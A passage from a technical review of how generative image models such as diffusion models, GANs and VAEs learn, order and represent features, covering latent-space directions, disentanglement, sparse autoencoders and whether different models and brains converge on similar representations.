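| 4 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | learned in some runs only |
| 9 or more | not learned in 1 million steps |

Copying began at around 460,000 steps, whatever the group size. Models trained on the harder rules eventually produced some valid pictures, but these were mostly copies. As in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, a larger network learned and copied sooner, and more training pictures delayed copying. The delay gave the models more time to find the rule. With groups of six, they failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures but learned it from sets of 4,096 to 16,384.

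A rule that covers a whole picture can still be easy to learn. The models learned the rule that a picture must contain a fixed number of cells of one colour about as quickly as the parity rule for groups of two or three. This rule involves all 36 cells, but it can be written as a penalty, $(\sum_i x_i-K)^2$, where $x_i$ is the colour of cell $i$ and $K$ is the required total, which expands into terms with at most two cells each. The difficulty seems to depend much more on how many cells the model has to consider jointly than on how far apart they are.

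By this measure, faces should be closer to the counting rule than to parity, because a few visible pixels of a face usually give some information about the hidden ones, such as skin tone or the direction of the light. Wang and colleagues did not test faces, but for this reason a neural network might learn them from far fewer examples than it would need for an arbitrary rule over the same number of pixels.

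Although the models had learned a rule, nearly all the valid groups in their new pictures had appeared somewhere in the training set. The pictures were new because they combined these groups in new ways. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* reports a related pattern in sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model.

This 2026 paper found that models first generated valid new sequences and only later reproduced their training data. They copied short fragments before whole sequences and common elements before rare ones. A model can therefore produce pictures that are technically new but draw on a narrow range of features.

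### Why a model learns some named features sooner

Pixel statistics are a long way from features that people name, such as a smile. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied named features using diffusion models that receive a description of the picture they should generate. They proposed that a model learns a concept faster when it has a stronger concept signal, meaning that the image changes more when the concept changes and everything else stays the same:

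$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $z$ is a list of concept values, such as colour and size, $z_i$ is one of those values, and $G$ is the process that turns the list into an image. The idea follows from how denoisers are trained, which is by penalising squared errors in pixel values. Ignoring a concept that changes the image a lot therefore produces a large error. Suppose a circle can be red or blue. With strong colours, the red and blue channels of each pixel in the circle might each differ by 0.8 between the two versions, and with muted colours by 0.2. Confusing the strong colours then produces 16 times as much squared error.

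Researchers trained models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The models learned colour sooner when the researchers increased the contrast between the colours, and size sooner when they increased the difference between the sizes.

The mistakes followed the same pattern. When asked for a small blue circle, a model at first drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, although the model is drawing a familiar combination of features, not reproducing particular training images. Later in training, the models' output shifted, often quite suddenly, from the familiar combination toward the one in the description.

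They repeated the test with CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The training set contained 30,000 photographs each of unsmiling men, smiling men and unsmiling women, but no smiling women. When asked for a smiling woman, the model at first generated unsmiling women, so it had learned sex before smiling. It later began to add smiles, but pictures that moved closer to one of the two features tended to move away from the other. The paper's main text describes the model as having learned to generalize to smiling women, but according to the appendix, it had not fully mastered the combination when training ended after 2 million steps.

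The order fits the theory, since a smile mostly changes the area around the mouth, while men and women also tend to differ in hair and face shape. But the CelebA result is only weak support, because Park and colleagues assumed that sex has the stronger signal. They could not check this because nobody can write down the process $G$ for real photographs. The experiments with circles are much better evidence, because the researchers changed the signal themselves and the learning speed changed with it.

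### Hidden capabilities

A model may be able to draw something before it does so in response to an ordinary request. Park and colleagues call this a hidden capability. To look for it, they saved copies of the circle model during training and tried two other ways of getting them to draw a small blue circle. One was to alter the internal numbers that represent the description, strengthening the part for "blue" and weakening the part for "large". The other was to ask for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures.

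Both methods worked reliably from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary requests worked only after about 8,000 steps in some runs, and never in others. The researchers tried several strengths for each method and reported the best result for the exaggerated requests, which gives these methods an advantage over ordinary requests. But neither method worked much before 6,000 steps, so trying several strengths was not enough to produce the right picture from a model that had not yet learned to draw it.

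In a further test, the researchers took the part of the finished model that interprets descriptions and put it into copies saved earlier in training. If the finished model could follow the ordinary request, these copies could too, starting from about the point in training when the interventions had begun to work. This suggests that the model first learns to vary colour and size independently, and then learns to connect descriptions to that ability.

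The CelebA model showed the same gap when the missing combination was women wearing hats. After 2 million training steps, it still drew women without hats in response to ordinary requests. But the researchers could get it to draw women with hats from about 500,000 steps onward by altering its internal numbers. Testing with ordinary requests alone would have missed this ability.

Incomplete descriptions can also hide an ability. In another experiment, the team trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but left the word "red" out of some or all of the descriptions of triangles. The more often they left it out, the more the models treated redness as part of being a triangle. When the word was always missing, a request for a blue triangle produced a red one. When half of the descriptions lacked the word, exaggerated requests for blue worked after about 1,000 steps, while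 ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

### The order within one picture

A trained diffusion model also determines the features of each picture in a certain order as it removes the noise. To study this order, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added a chosen amount of noise to ImageNet photographs and had a diffusion model remove it. Any feature that changed must have been not yet determined at that noise level.

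With a little noise, only details changed, such as the leopard's eyes. About halfway through the noising process, the subject suddenly changed, and the leopard might become a wolf or a butterfly. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. Small features sometimes survived the change. The butterfly had the leopard's colours and black spots, and in another example a sofa's armrests took their shape from a car's headlights.

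The researchers checked this on 10,000 photographs by comparing an image classifier's responses before and after. The responses of its final layer, which identify the subject, became much less similar at the transition. The responses of its early layers, which reflect local features, changed gradually, and beyond the transition they were more similar than those of any other layer. This goes against an earlier claim, based on CelebA faces, that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

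The same thing happens in the Random Hierarchy Model, where the researchers could calculate the best possible denoiser exactly. Each high-level symbol has to be inferred from its parts. Below a certain noise level, combining the parts makes up for the uncertainty in each one. Above it, the uncertainty grows from level to level, and in a deep hierarchy the symbol at the top becomes impossible to recover. Individual low-level symbols have no such threshold. A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), found that features change together in groups, which are largest near the transition, and confirmed this in both images and text.

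Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured the order more directly. They compared a denoiser that is told a feature $Y$ of the clean picture with one that is not. If the hint helps a lot at some noise level, that is where the feature is being settled. The exact relation is

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}I(Y;X_\gamma)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{without hint}}(\gamma)-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{with hint}}(\gamma)\big]$$

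where $\gamma$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $I(Y;X_\gamma)$ is the information that the noisy picture $X_\gamma$ contains about the feature. In small pictures, broad variations in brightness came before fine ones, as expected.

In the ImageNet experiment, the denoiser received first the picture's category, then the outline of the object, and then the edges within the picture. Surprisingly, for models that work directly on pixels, the outline entered earlier and more strongly than the category. Layout and subject are both largely settled while the picture is still very noisy, but the model may settle the layout first. The order depends on how the model represents pictures. Of the four representations tested, only RAE gave a clear order of category, outline and edges. RAE models generate the internal features of a network previously trained to analyse images, and a decoder then turns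 these features into pixels.

The noise levels may also correspond to broader and narrower categories. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the score to find the most probable pictures at different noise levels. At low noise, these were individual examples. As the noise increased, they merged into a smaller number of typical pictures, some of which represented whole classes of object.

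Coarse features appear first because they stand out from heavy noise, regardless of when the network learned them. A denoiser that had learned everything at once would produce the same order. The Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, behaves this way. When $\sigma$ is 10, it keeps half of an eigenface with a variance of 100 but only 1 percent of one with a variance of 1. When $\sigma$ has fallen to 1, it keeps 99 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second.

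The fully connected network that Wang and Pehlevan trained on faces learned outlines before details, and it also generated them in that order. In the ImageNet models, the orders of learning and generation are nearly opposite. Favero and colleagues' model learned textures first and coherent objects last during training, but when a trained model generates a picture, it determines the object early and the texture late.

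The order in which a picture's features form indicates where a partly trained model's mistakes will show up. Poor denoising spoils the layout at high noise levels and the details at low ones. The linear theory predicts that a network's weights for high noise levels improve faster, which should favour layout. But the early ImageNet pictures have good textures and no coherent objects, which suggests that this advantage is too small to make up for the greater difficulty of learning how a whole scene is arranged.

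## Are the features people name separate inside the model?

In a trained face generator, features such as a smile, age or glasses usually correspond to directions in the latent space. Moving a face's latent code along one of these directions changes the feature gradually and leaves much of the face unchanged. But some directions overlap, so adding glasses can also make the person look older, and the individual numbers in the code seldom correspond to features people have names for. Certain training methods do make single numbers match named features, but they rely on built-in assumptions, because photographs alone do not determine how to divide a face into features.

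### Adding and subtracting faces

The smiling man that DCGAN produced came from simple arithmetic on latent codes. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained the model on about 350,000 faces that software had found in photographs from the web. They then chose three generated faces for each description, averaged the three codes, and calculated

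$$z_{\text{smiling man}} = \bar z_{\text{smiling woman}} - \bar z_{\text{neutral woman}} + \bar z_{\text{neutral man}}$$

Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the average code is (0.4, 0.6) for smiling women, (0.5, −0.2) for neutral women and (−0.3, −0.1) for neutral men. Subtracting the neutral women's average from the smiling women's gives (−0.1, 0.8), the change that goes with smiling. Adding this change to the neutral men's average gives (−0.4, 0.7), which the generator turns into an image of a smiling man. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the same calculation for adding glasses to a woman's face.

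Radford and colleagues got unstable results when they used one face per description instead of averaging three. This is probably because any two women differ in hair or head angle as well as in their smiles, and the subtraction includes those differences too. Averaging cancels some of them. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces, so the regularity is in the latent space, not the photographs. The team also built a "turn" direction from faces looking left and right, and adding varying amounts of it to other faces gradually rotated their heads. They published examples of these results but did not report a success rate.

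### Finding a direction with a classifier

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found directions more systematically and measured how well they worked. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and scored each one for five features with a separate network trained on CelebA's labels. For each feature, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on 70 percent of them.

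The classifier received the 512 numbers of each latent code, not the picture. For smiling, it fit a flat boundary between the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. The direction $n$ perpendicular to that boundary is the smile direction. To edit a face with code $z$, the model generates a new picture from $z + \alpha n$. A larger $\alpha$ produces a bigger smile, and a negative $\alpha$ removes it.

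| Feature | Accuracy on clear cases | Accuracy on all other faces | Overlap with the "male" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head angle | 100.0% | 90.3% | −0.05 |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% | −0.10 |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% | 0.49 |
| Sex | 98.7% | 84.2% | 1 |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% | 0.52 |

The clear cases are the 6,000 high- and low-scoring faces left out of training. Accuracy is lower on the other 480,000 partly because many are borderline, such as middle-aged people, and partly because the scoring network makes mistakes. Always answering "no glasses" would probably have scored higher than the 80.1 percent reported for glasses, because Progressive GAN rarely draws them.

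Editing is a better test than classification because it shows whether the direction controls the picture. Moving codes along each direction changed its feature smoothly, and could turn heads further than in most of the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 flawed faces by hand to find a direction for picture quality, which they used to repair flaws. Almost all randomly drawn codes lie within 5 units of any given boundary. When an edit pushed a code well beyond that distance, the picture no longer looked like the same person.

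### What else changes

The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between each direction and the one that makes a face more male. The age direction has a similarity of 0.49, so moving a code 3 units along it also moves the code about 1.5 units in the male direction. As a result, making a woman's face older tends to turn it into a man's. Age and glasses also overlap, with a similarity of 0.38, while head angle and smile are nearly independent of the other features.

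These overlaps resemble the correlations among the generated faces, which were 0.42 between age and being male, 0.47 between glasses and being male, and 0.35 between age and glasses. Shen and colleagues trace them to the training photographs in CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. If they are right, the features overlap because the model accurately learned which ones go together in the photographs.

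An editor can remove the overlap by subtracting the unwanted part of the direction:

$$n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}}\cdot n_{\text{male}})\,n_{\text{male}}$$

The new direction is at right angles to the male direction and is about 87 percent as long as the original. In the published examples, moving along it aged women without turning them into men, and a similar correction added glasses without changing age or sex. But someone has to know in advance which features to protect.

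StyleGAN uses a small network to convert random numbers into a style code. Features were easier to separate in the style code than in the random numbers, especially for large edits. But moving along the age direction in the style code also added glasses, even though that direction was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. Subtracting the overlap between the two directions didn't fix this, because they barely overlapped. Right angles in the latent space therefore don't guarantee that two features are separate in the picture.

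*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) examined the individual channel settings that the style code controls in each layer. Changing a single channel's setting disturbed other attributes less than moving along a direction in the style code did.

### A vocabulary of directions

A classifier can find only features that someone has thought to label. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) instead generated directions and then asked people to describe them. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places, so their results concern scenes, not faces.

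Random directions change many things at once. To find simpler ones, the team searched for directions that barely changed the output of a chosen layer, so that fewer features could vary. They collected 1,280 directions and applied each to cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Online workers wrote 5,120 descriptions of what changed, using 2,800 distinct terms, 1,372 of them more than once. Of the most common terms, 48 percent were attributes such as "brighter", 32 percent were objects, and 20 percent described geometry.

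Most descriptions mentioned several changes. To isolate single words, the team assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of one direction for "tall", one for "red" and one for "building", and used regression to find the word directions that best reproduced the originals. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the red of hair is not the red of brick. Regression also assigns a direction to every word, whether or not the model separates the concept. The evidence that it does comes from a further test, in which people saw an original picture and four altered versions and had to pick the one that showed a given concept:

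| What the team tested | Correct choices (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|
| New pictures of the same kind of scene | 66% |
| A different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two concepts combined | 44% |

Within one kind of scene, people recognised 94 percent of the concepts more often than chance. Concepts transferred much less well between scenes. Some failures make sense because a lake has no natural place for kitchen appliances, but other concepts failed even though people had used the same word for both scenes. Brightening a kitchen may mean adding lamps, while brightening a cottage means stronger sun, and one direction may not do both. Some directions did transfer, including one that added snow to a market even though the training pictures of markets had none.

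Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the directions combine well, but the 44 percent accuracy supports this only weakly. Of the three wrong options, one contained only the first concept and another only the second, so a person who could reliably see just one of the two concepts would be right half the time. The result does show that people could recognise the combined edits at least partly, and it held equally well for pairs of words that had never appeared in the same description.

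### One number for each feature

A direction usually changes all the numbers in a code at once. Researchers call a code disentangled if each number controls a single feature, and complete if a single number controls each feature. The best-known method for producing such codes is the β-VAE, which changes one thing in an ordinary VAE. It multiplies the penalty that pulls the codes toward a standard bell-shaped distribution by a constant, β, usually greater than 1:

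$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \times \text{distance from the standard distribution}$$

In the standard distribution, all the numbers are independent. A larger β pushes the model to keep them independent and use fewer of them, but it also makes the pictures blurrier.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested whether single units in a β-VAE's code matched single neurons in the macaque brain. They reused recordings of 159 neurons in AM, one of the regions that respond to faces, from two monkeys viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained the β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs. One neuron's firing, for example, followed the unit for smiling, and another's followed the unit for sex.

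To measure the match, they predicted each neuron's firing from all of a model's units, using a form of regression that keeps as few units as possible. If the model has $D$ units and $p_d$ is the share of the regression weight on unit $d$, the neuron's alignment score is

$$1 + \sum_d p_d \log_D p_d$$

With four units, a neuron scores 1 if all the weight is on one of them, 0.5 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. A model's overall score is an average weighted toward neurons the model predicts strongly. Neurons that no unit predicts do not lower the score.

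The β-VAEs scored as high as small groups of real neurons that the team tested against the full 159 in the same way ($p$ = 0.43 for the difference). These scores were below perfect because several neurons often respond to similar features. All the comparison models scored lower (each $p$ < 0.01), including eigenfaces, an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, two networks trained to identify people, and a landmark-based description like the one Chang and Tsao had used. Replacing the neurons with random mixtures of neurons sharply lowered the β-VAEs' scores. This suggests that the axes of individual neurons are special, although each mixture averaged all 159 neurons with positive weights, which changes the responses more drastically than choosing different axes would.

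Part of the β-VAEs' lead probably comes from how the team selected them. The team trained 400 and kept the 51 whose units agreed best with those of other models trained with the same β, but chose the ordinary VAEs by how well they fitted the photographs. Across all 400 β-VAEs, this agreement had a correlation of 0.96 with alignment to the neurons, so selecting for agreement also selected for alignment. Still, the correlation means that the models with the most consistently separated features also matched the neurons best.

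Alignment does not measure how much of a face the units cover. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much of the response as all 50 numbers of the landmark description in only about 10 percent of the neurons. Higgins and colleagues accept that their units cannot fully describe a face, and report that a larger, better-aligned collection of photographs yields at least twice as many units. Still, the team used the activity of 12 neurons, each of which predicted one unit, to reconstruct recognisable faces that the model had not seen in training. People judged these reconstructions as good as those from an ordinary VAE using 27 neurons.

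The match also depends on when one measures. Higgins and colleagues counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each face appeared, and Shi and colleagues later found that face cells switch axes during this period. The match is therefore with a cell's average response, which may blend two codes.

### How many of the numbers have names?

Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people what happened to a face as each of 11 units changed, and asked them to choose from 16 labels or "none of the above". On average, 32 percent chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with 12 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 to 71 percent and exceeded 30 percent for six units. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as hair length and hair density.

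The proportion was higher in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024), but the researchers named the features themselves. They trained a related model, FactorVAE, on CelebA and agreed on names for 16 of its 24 numbers. Five of the 16 concerned hair, so some numbers shared a name. The remaining eight changed either several things at once or nothing the researchers could describe.

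Soulos and Isik also used the numbers to predict activity in the face areas of four people's brains, and found that the predictions were about as good as those from an ordinary VAE's numbers. This doesn't conflict with the monkey results, because the prediction for each point in the brain was a weighted sum of all 24 numbers, which works equally well whether features are separate or linearly mixed.

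### Why photographs alone cannot settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can reliably separate features from unlabelled examples without an inductive bias. A simplified case shows why. Suppose faces vary in only two ways, age and smile, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Model A has one number for each. Model B uses these two numbers instead:

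$$a = \frac{\text{age}+\text{smile}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{age}-\text{smile}}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Model B can recover age and smile from them and then draw the face exactly as model A would. Both models therefore produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. But in model B, changing $a$ alone changes both age and smile. Because training compares only pictures, it cannot favour model A over model B.

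The example is simple because rotating bell curves leaves them unchanged. For other distributions, one can stretch each number until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Under the theorem, any two or more independent features with a smooth enough distribution have infinitely many scrambled codes in which every number affects every feature.

As with the curse of dimensionality, the proof rules out success for a learner with no preferences. Locatello and colleagues say that separation may still be possible in practice, if a method favours certain codes and real images happen to fit them. Extra information, such as video or pairs of pictures known to share a feature, can also help. The theorem doesn't rule out Shen and colleagues' method, because their classifier used labels. In model B, smiling is still a single direction, running diagonally across the two numbers,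 and a classifier trained on labelled examples would find it.

To test existing methods for separating features, Locatello and colleagues used six of them, including the β-VAE, to train more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images such as shapes and toy cars. They scored how well each model separated the features, using labels it had not seen. The choice of method accounted for 37 percent of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together for 59 percent. The rest came from the random starting point. No measure they tried could identify the good models without labels. Settings that did well on one collection and measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9 percent of the time on a different collection and measure. Better separation did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed for later learning.

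The monkey study is more encouraging because most of its well-separated β-VAEs learned roughly the same features from faces. It selected models with a newer method, based on the idea that models that mix features together will each mix them differently. This method can work only if some bias already leads many of the models to the same separated code. Neither study shows what in the network or the photographs causes that bias.

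Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that each unit of a network trained with labels will match one underlying factor if there are as many units as factors, neither units nor factors take negative values, training favours low activity, and the data meet some further assumptions. Rotating such a code would generally make some values negative, so the scrambling in model B can't happen here. In simulations, units matched single factors only when both units and factors were non-negative. Faces may not meet these conditions, because head angle, for example, varies in both directions from straight ahead.

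### Sparse features inside diffusion models

A diffusion model's internal activations are long lists of numbers that change at every denoising step, and it has no short latent code like a GAN's. Some researchers edit pictures by moving these activations along chosen directions, much as with GANs. Park and colleagues' hat experiment showed that this can reveal abilities that don't appear in response to ordinary requests. Since 2025, several teams have instead used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations down into a large dictionary of features without researchers choosing those features in advance.

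A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of dictionary directions $f_i$ with strengths $s_i$. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i s_i f_i\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |s_i|$$

so that the sum is accurate but uses few features at a time. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) for glasses, (0, 1) for a smile and roughly (0.7, 0.7) for a beard. An activation of (1.4, 1.4) could mean a beard with strength 2, or glasses and a smile with strength 1.4 each. The penalty is 2 for the beard and 2.8 for the pair, so the sparse autoencoder reports a beard.

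The penalty is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires, but it can give the wrong answer. If the face really had glasses and a smile but no beard, the answer would still be "beard". Zhou and Klindt proved that sparse methods can recover more factors than a network has units if few factors are active at once and the network keeps different combinations distinct. In their simulations, a dictionary learned without labels matched the true factors with a correlation of about 0.86 when only one factor was active at a time, and the match fell notably as more became active. Faces could be difficult because every face has an age, an expression, a head angle and lighting at once.

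Early work on image generators studied SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can generate a picture in a single step. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this work found the features in certain layers highly interpretable. That is a weaker result than a count of the features people can name, like those for the β-VAE and FactorVAE. A single-step model also cannot show how features develop, so the 2025 paper followed them through the successive steps of an ordinary diffusion model, where coarse structure emerges first.

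The teams compare features across noise levels in different ways. Some train a separate dictionary for each step and match the features afterwards, and others reuse a dictionary from one step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) learns one dictionary from whole sequences of steps, so each feature has its own time course. The choice may matter less for the middle layer of a U-Net at high noise, because *CASL* (2026), which includes a test on FFHQ faces, reports that activations in that layer vary only mildly during the noisier half of the process.

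*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary of features for all the U-Net's attention blocks and denoising steps. This let the researchers follow a concept through the network, and they found that the features that best represent it change from one block to the next. Related concepts share features, and artistic styles are spread over many. By suppressing selected features, the researchers could stop the model from drawing particular objects or styles, but sometimes traces of the erased concept remained or another concept took its place.

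## Do different models, and brains, arrive at the same idea of a face?

Face generators of different designs arrange faces so similarly that a simple formula can translate one model's latent code into another's and keep much of the picture intact. Networks trained for quite different purposes can also predict about equally well which randomly chosen faces people find similar. But the agreement is weaker on harder tests, and some of it could come from shared training photographs.

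### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a general reason to expect agreement. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, combines three claims:

1. The world can be summarised in few variables. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there.
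2. People use these summaries, which are the objects and concepts of ordinary thought.
3. Many kinds of mind converge on them, so a wide variety of learning systems will use approximately the same ones.

For someone across the street, for example, a passer-by's expression may matter, but the position of each skin cell does not.

Wentworth claims that a summary that leaves out most of a system's fine detail is usually enough to predict the system's effects on its surroundings. He argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. The rough estimate that a few hundred numbers describe a face photograph fits the claim only loosely, because some of those numbers describe strands of hair, which make no difference to anyone across the street.

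The claim that models learn the same concepts as people would be wrong if the best summaries matched no human concepts. Face models contain units that nobody can name, which is mild evidence against the claim, although people may also use features they have no words for. The claim that different systems converge would be wrong if two systems predicted the same world equally well using summaries that couldn't be translated into each other. Agreement between two networks isn't enough to confirm convergence, because they may agree only because they share a design or a training set.

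*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Experiments that compare models test the claim about similarity, which could be true even if the mathematics is wrong.

### Translating between face generators

The two denoisers that drew the same faces after training on separate photographs had the same design. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, compared four different face generators: a basic VAE, a more advanced split VAE, a basic GAN, and StyleGAN. They trained the first three on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA images and used an existing StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ.

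To translate between two models, they encoded the same photographs with both and used linear regression to find the table of weights $M$ that best predicted one code from the other:

$$\hat z_2 = M z_1$$

Each number in the new code is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. About 150 photographs were enough to determine the weights. Asperti and Tonelli chose photographs with extreme values on the seven code numbers that mattered most for rebuilding images. For the GANs, they trained an extra network to estimate each photograph's code.

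| From | To | Error when the first model rebuilds the photograph | Error after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | second VAE of the same design | 0.0073 | 0.0103 |
| VAE | split VAE | 0.0073 | 0.0105 |
| Split VAE | VAE | 0.0035 | 0.0125 |
| VAE | GAN | 0.0073 | 0.0339 |
| Split VAE | GAN | 0.0035 | 0.0388 |
| GAN | VAE | 0.0284 | 0.0254 |
| GAN | second GAN of the same design | 0.0284 | 0.0335 |

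The errors are average squared differences from the pixels of the original photograph. Asperti and Tonelli compare them with 0.116, the average for two random CelebA photographs. A stricter baseline is a program that always outputs the average face, which would have about half that error, or 0.058. Against this baseline, translations between VAEs preserve around 80 percent of the variation among photographs, while translations into the GAN preserve 33 to 42 percent.

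Much of the error with the GAN is present before translation. The GAN's error is already 0.0284 when it rebuilds a photograph from its own estimated code, and translating that code into the VAE's lowers the error slightly. The translated pictures kept the pose, colours and background, but details of the face could change. Pixel error depends heavily on background and lighting, so these scores are better evidence that the models arrange overall appearance in a similar way than that they share features for telling people apart.

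StyleGAN could not reproduce the photographs chosen to determine the map. Its error on them was almost ten times its error on pictures it had generated, and searching directly for better codes didn't help. When Asperti and Tonelli used StyleGAN's own pictures instead, linear maps to and from the split VAE worked fairly well. The agreement therefore covers only faces that StyleGAN can generate.

A linear map keeps straight lines straight, so if moving in some direction adds a smile in one model, moving in a matching direction should add a smile in the other, to the extent that the map is accurate. But a linear map can also rotate a code, so it could translate perfectly between a model that separates age from smiling and one that mixes them. The generators may therefore share a space of faces without dividing it into the same features.

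Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for single units that match across different models. They generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN and recorded where in each picture every unit of the GAN was active. They did the same for other vision models given these pictures, then paired units that were each among the other's five closest matches. They called GAN units with partners in all the other models "Rosetta neurons". Some respond to edges and others to concepts such as "face".

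Any two models have a closest pair of units, so finding a match is weak evidence on its own. Dravid and colleagues provided better evidence by using matches to help a GAN find its own version of a sketch or cartoon, which would be unlikely to work if the paired units responded to unrelated things. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matched units in diffusion models and in models trained on captioned images, at five sizes up to about four billion weights.

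### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models improve, their internal representations become more similar because they are converging on one statistical model of reality. The paper predicts this even for models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. Its title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Here, photographs and sentences are the shadows, cast by the same world. The experiments use pictures of all kinds, so they bear on faces only indirectly.

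The internal numbers of two models mean different things, so researchers compare which items each model treats as similar. For each item $i$, they list its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculate the share that appears on both lists:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If each model has ten neighbours for an item and two are in common, that item scores 0.2. The final score is the average over all items. For 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

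Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. Better language models had representations more like those of the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or real disagreement.

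They offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world, in which certain learners set the similarity of two things according to how often they occur together:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The fraction is 1 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and larger if they do so more often. If pictures and words both recorded every event without losing anything, these frequencies would be the same for both, and the two learners would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition. A caption, for example, leaves out most of what a photograph of a face shows.

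### How much of the agreement comes from the measurement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can appear to agree more when they don't. Some measures give unrelated models a score above zero, and that score grows with the number of units per layer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, and doubling both depths raises that to 1,152.

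To correct for both, the team shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, repeated the measurement, and counted only similarity above the shuffled level. After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement largely stopped showing convergence, but neighbour overlap still showed it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that different models place the same things close together, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) disputes part of their conclusion. It shows that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

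Even the neighbour scores may exaggerate the agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree on a neighbour just because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car.

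When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which tests broad categories instead of fine distinctions. When the team ranked 55 language models by reasoning ability, the newest ones did not continue the trend toward better agreement.

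This suggests that image and language models probably both separate faces from cars but organise individual faces differently. Two image models are likely to share much finer distinctions.

### Does shared training data explain the agreement?

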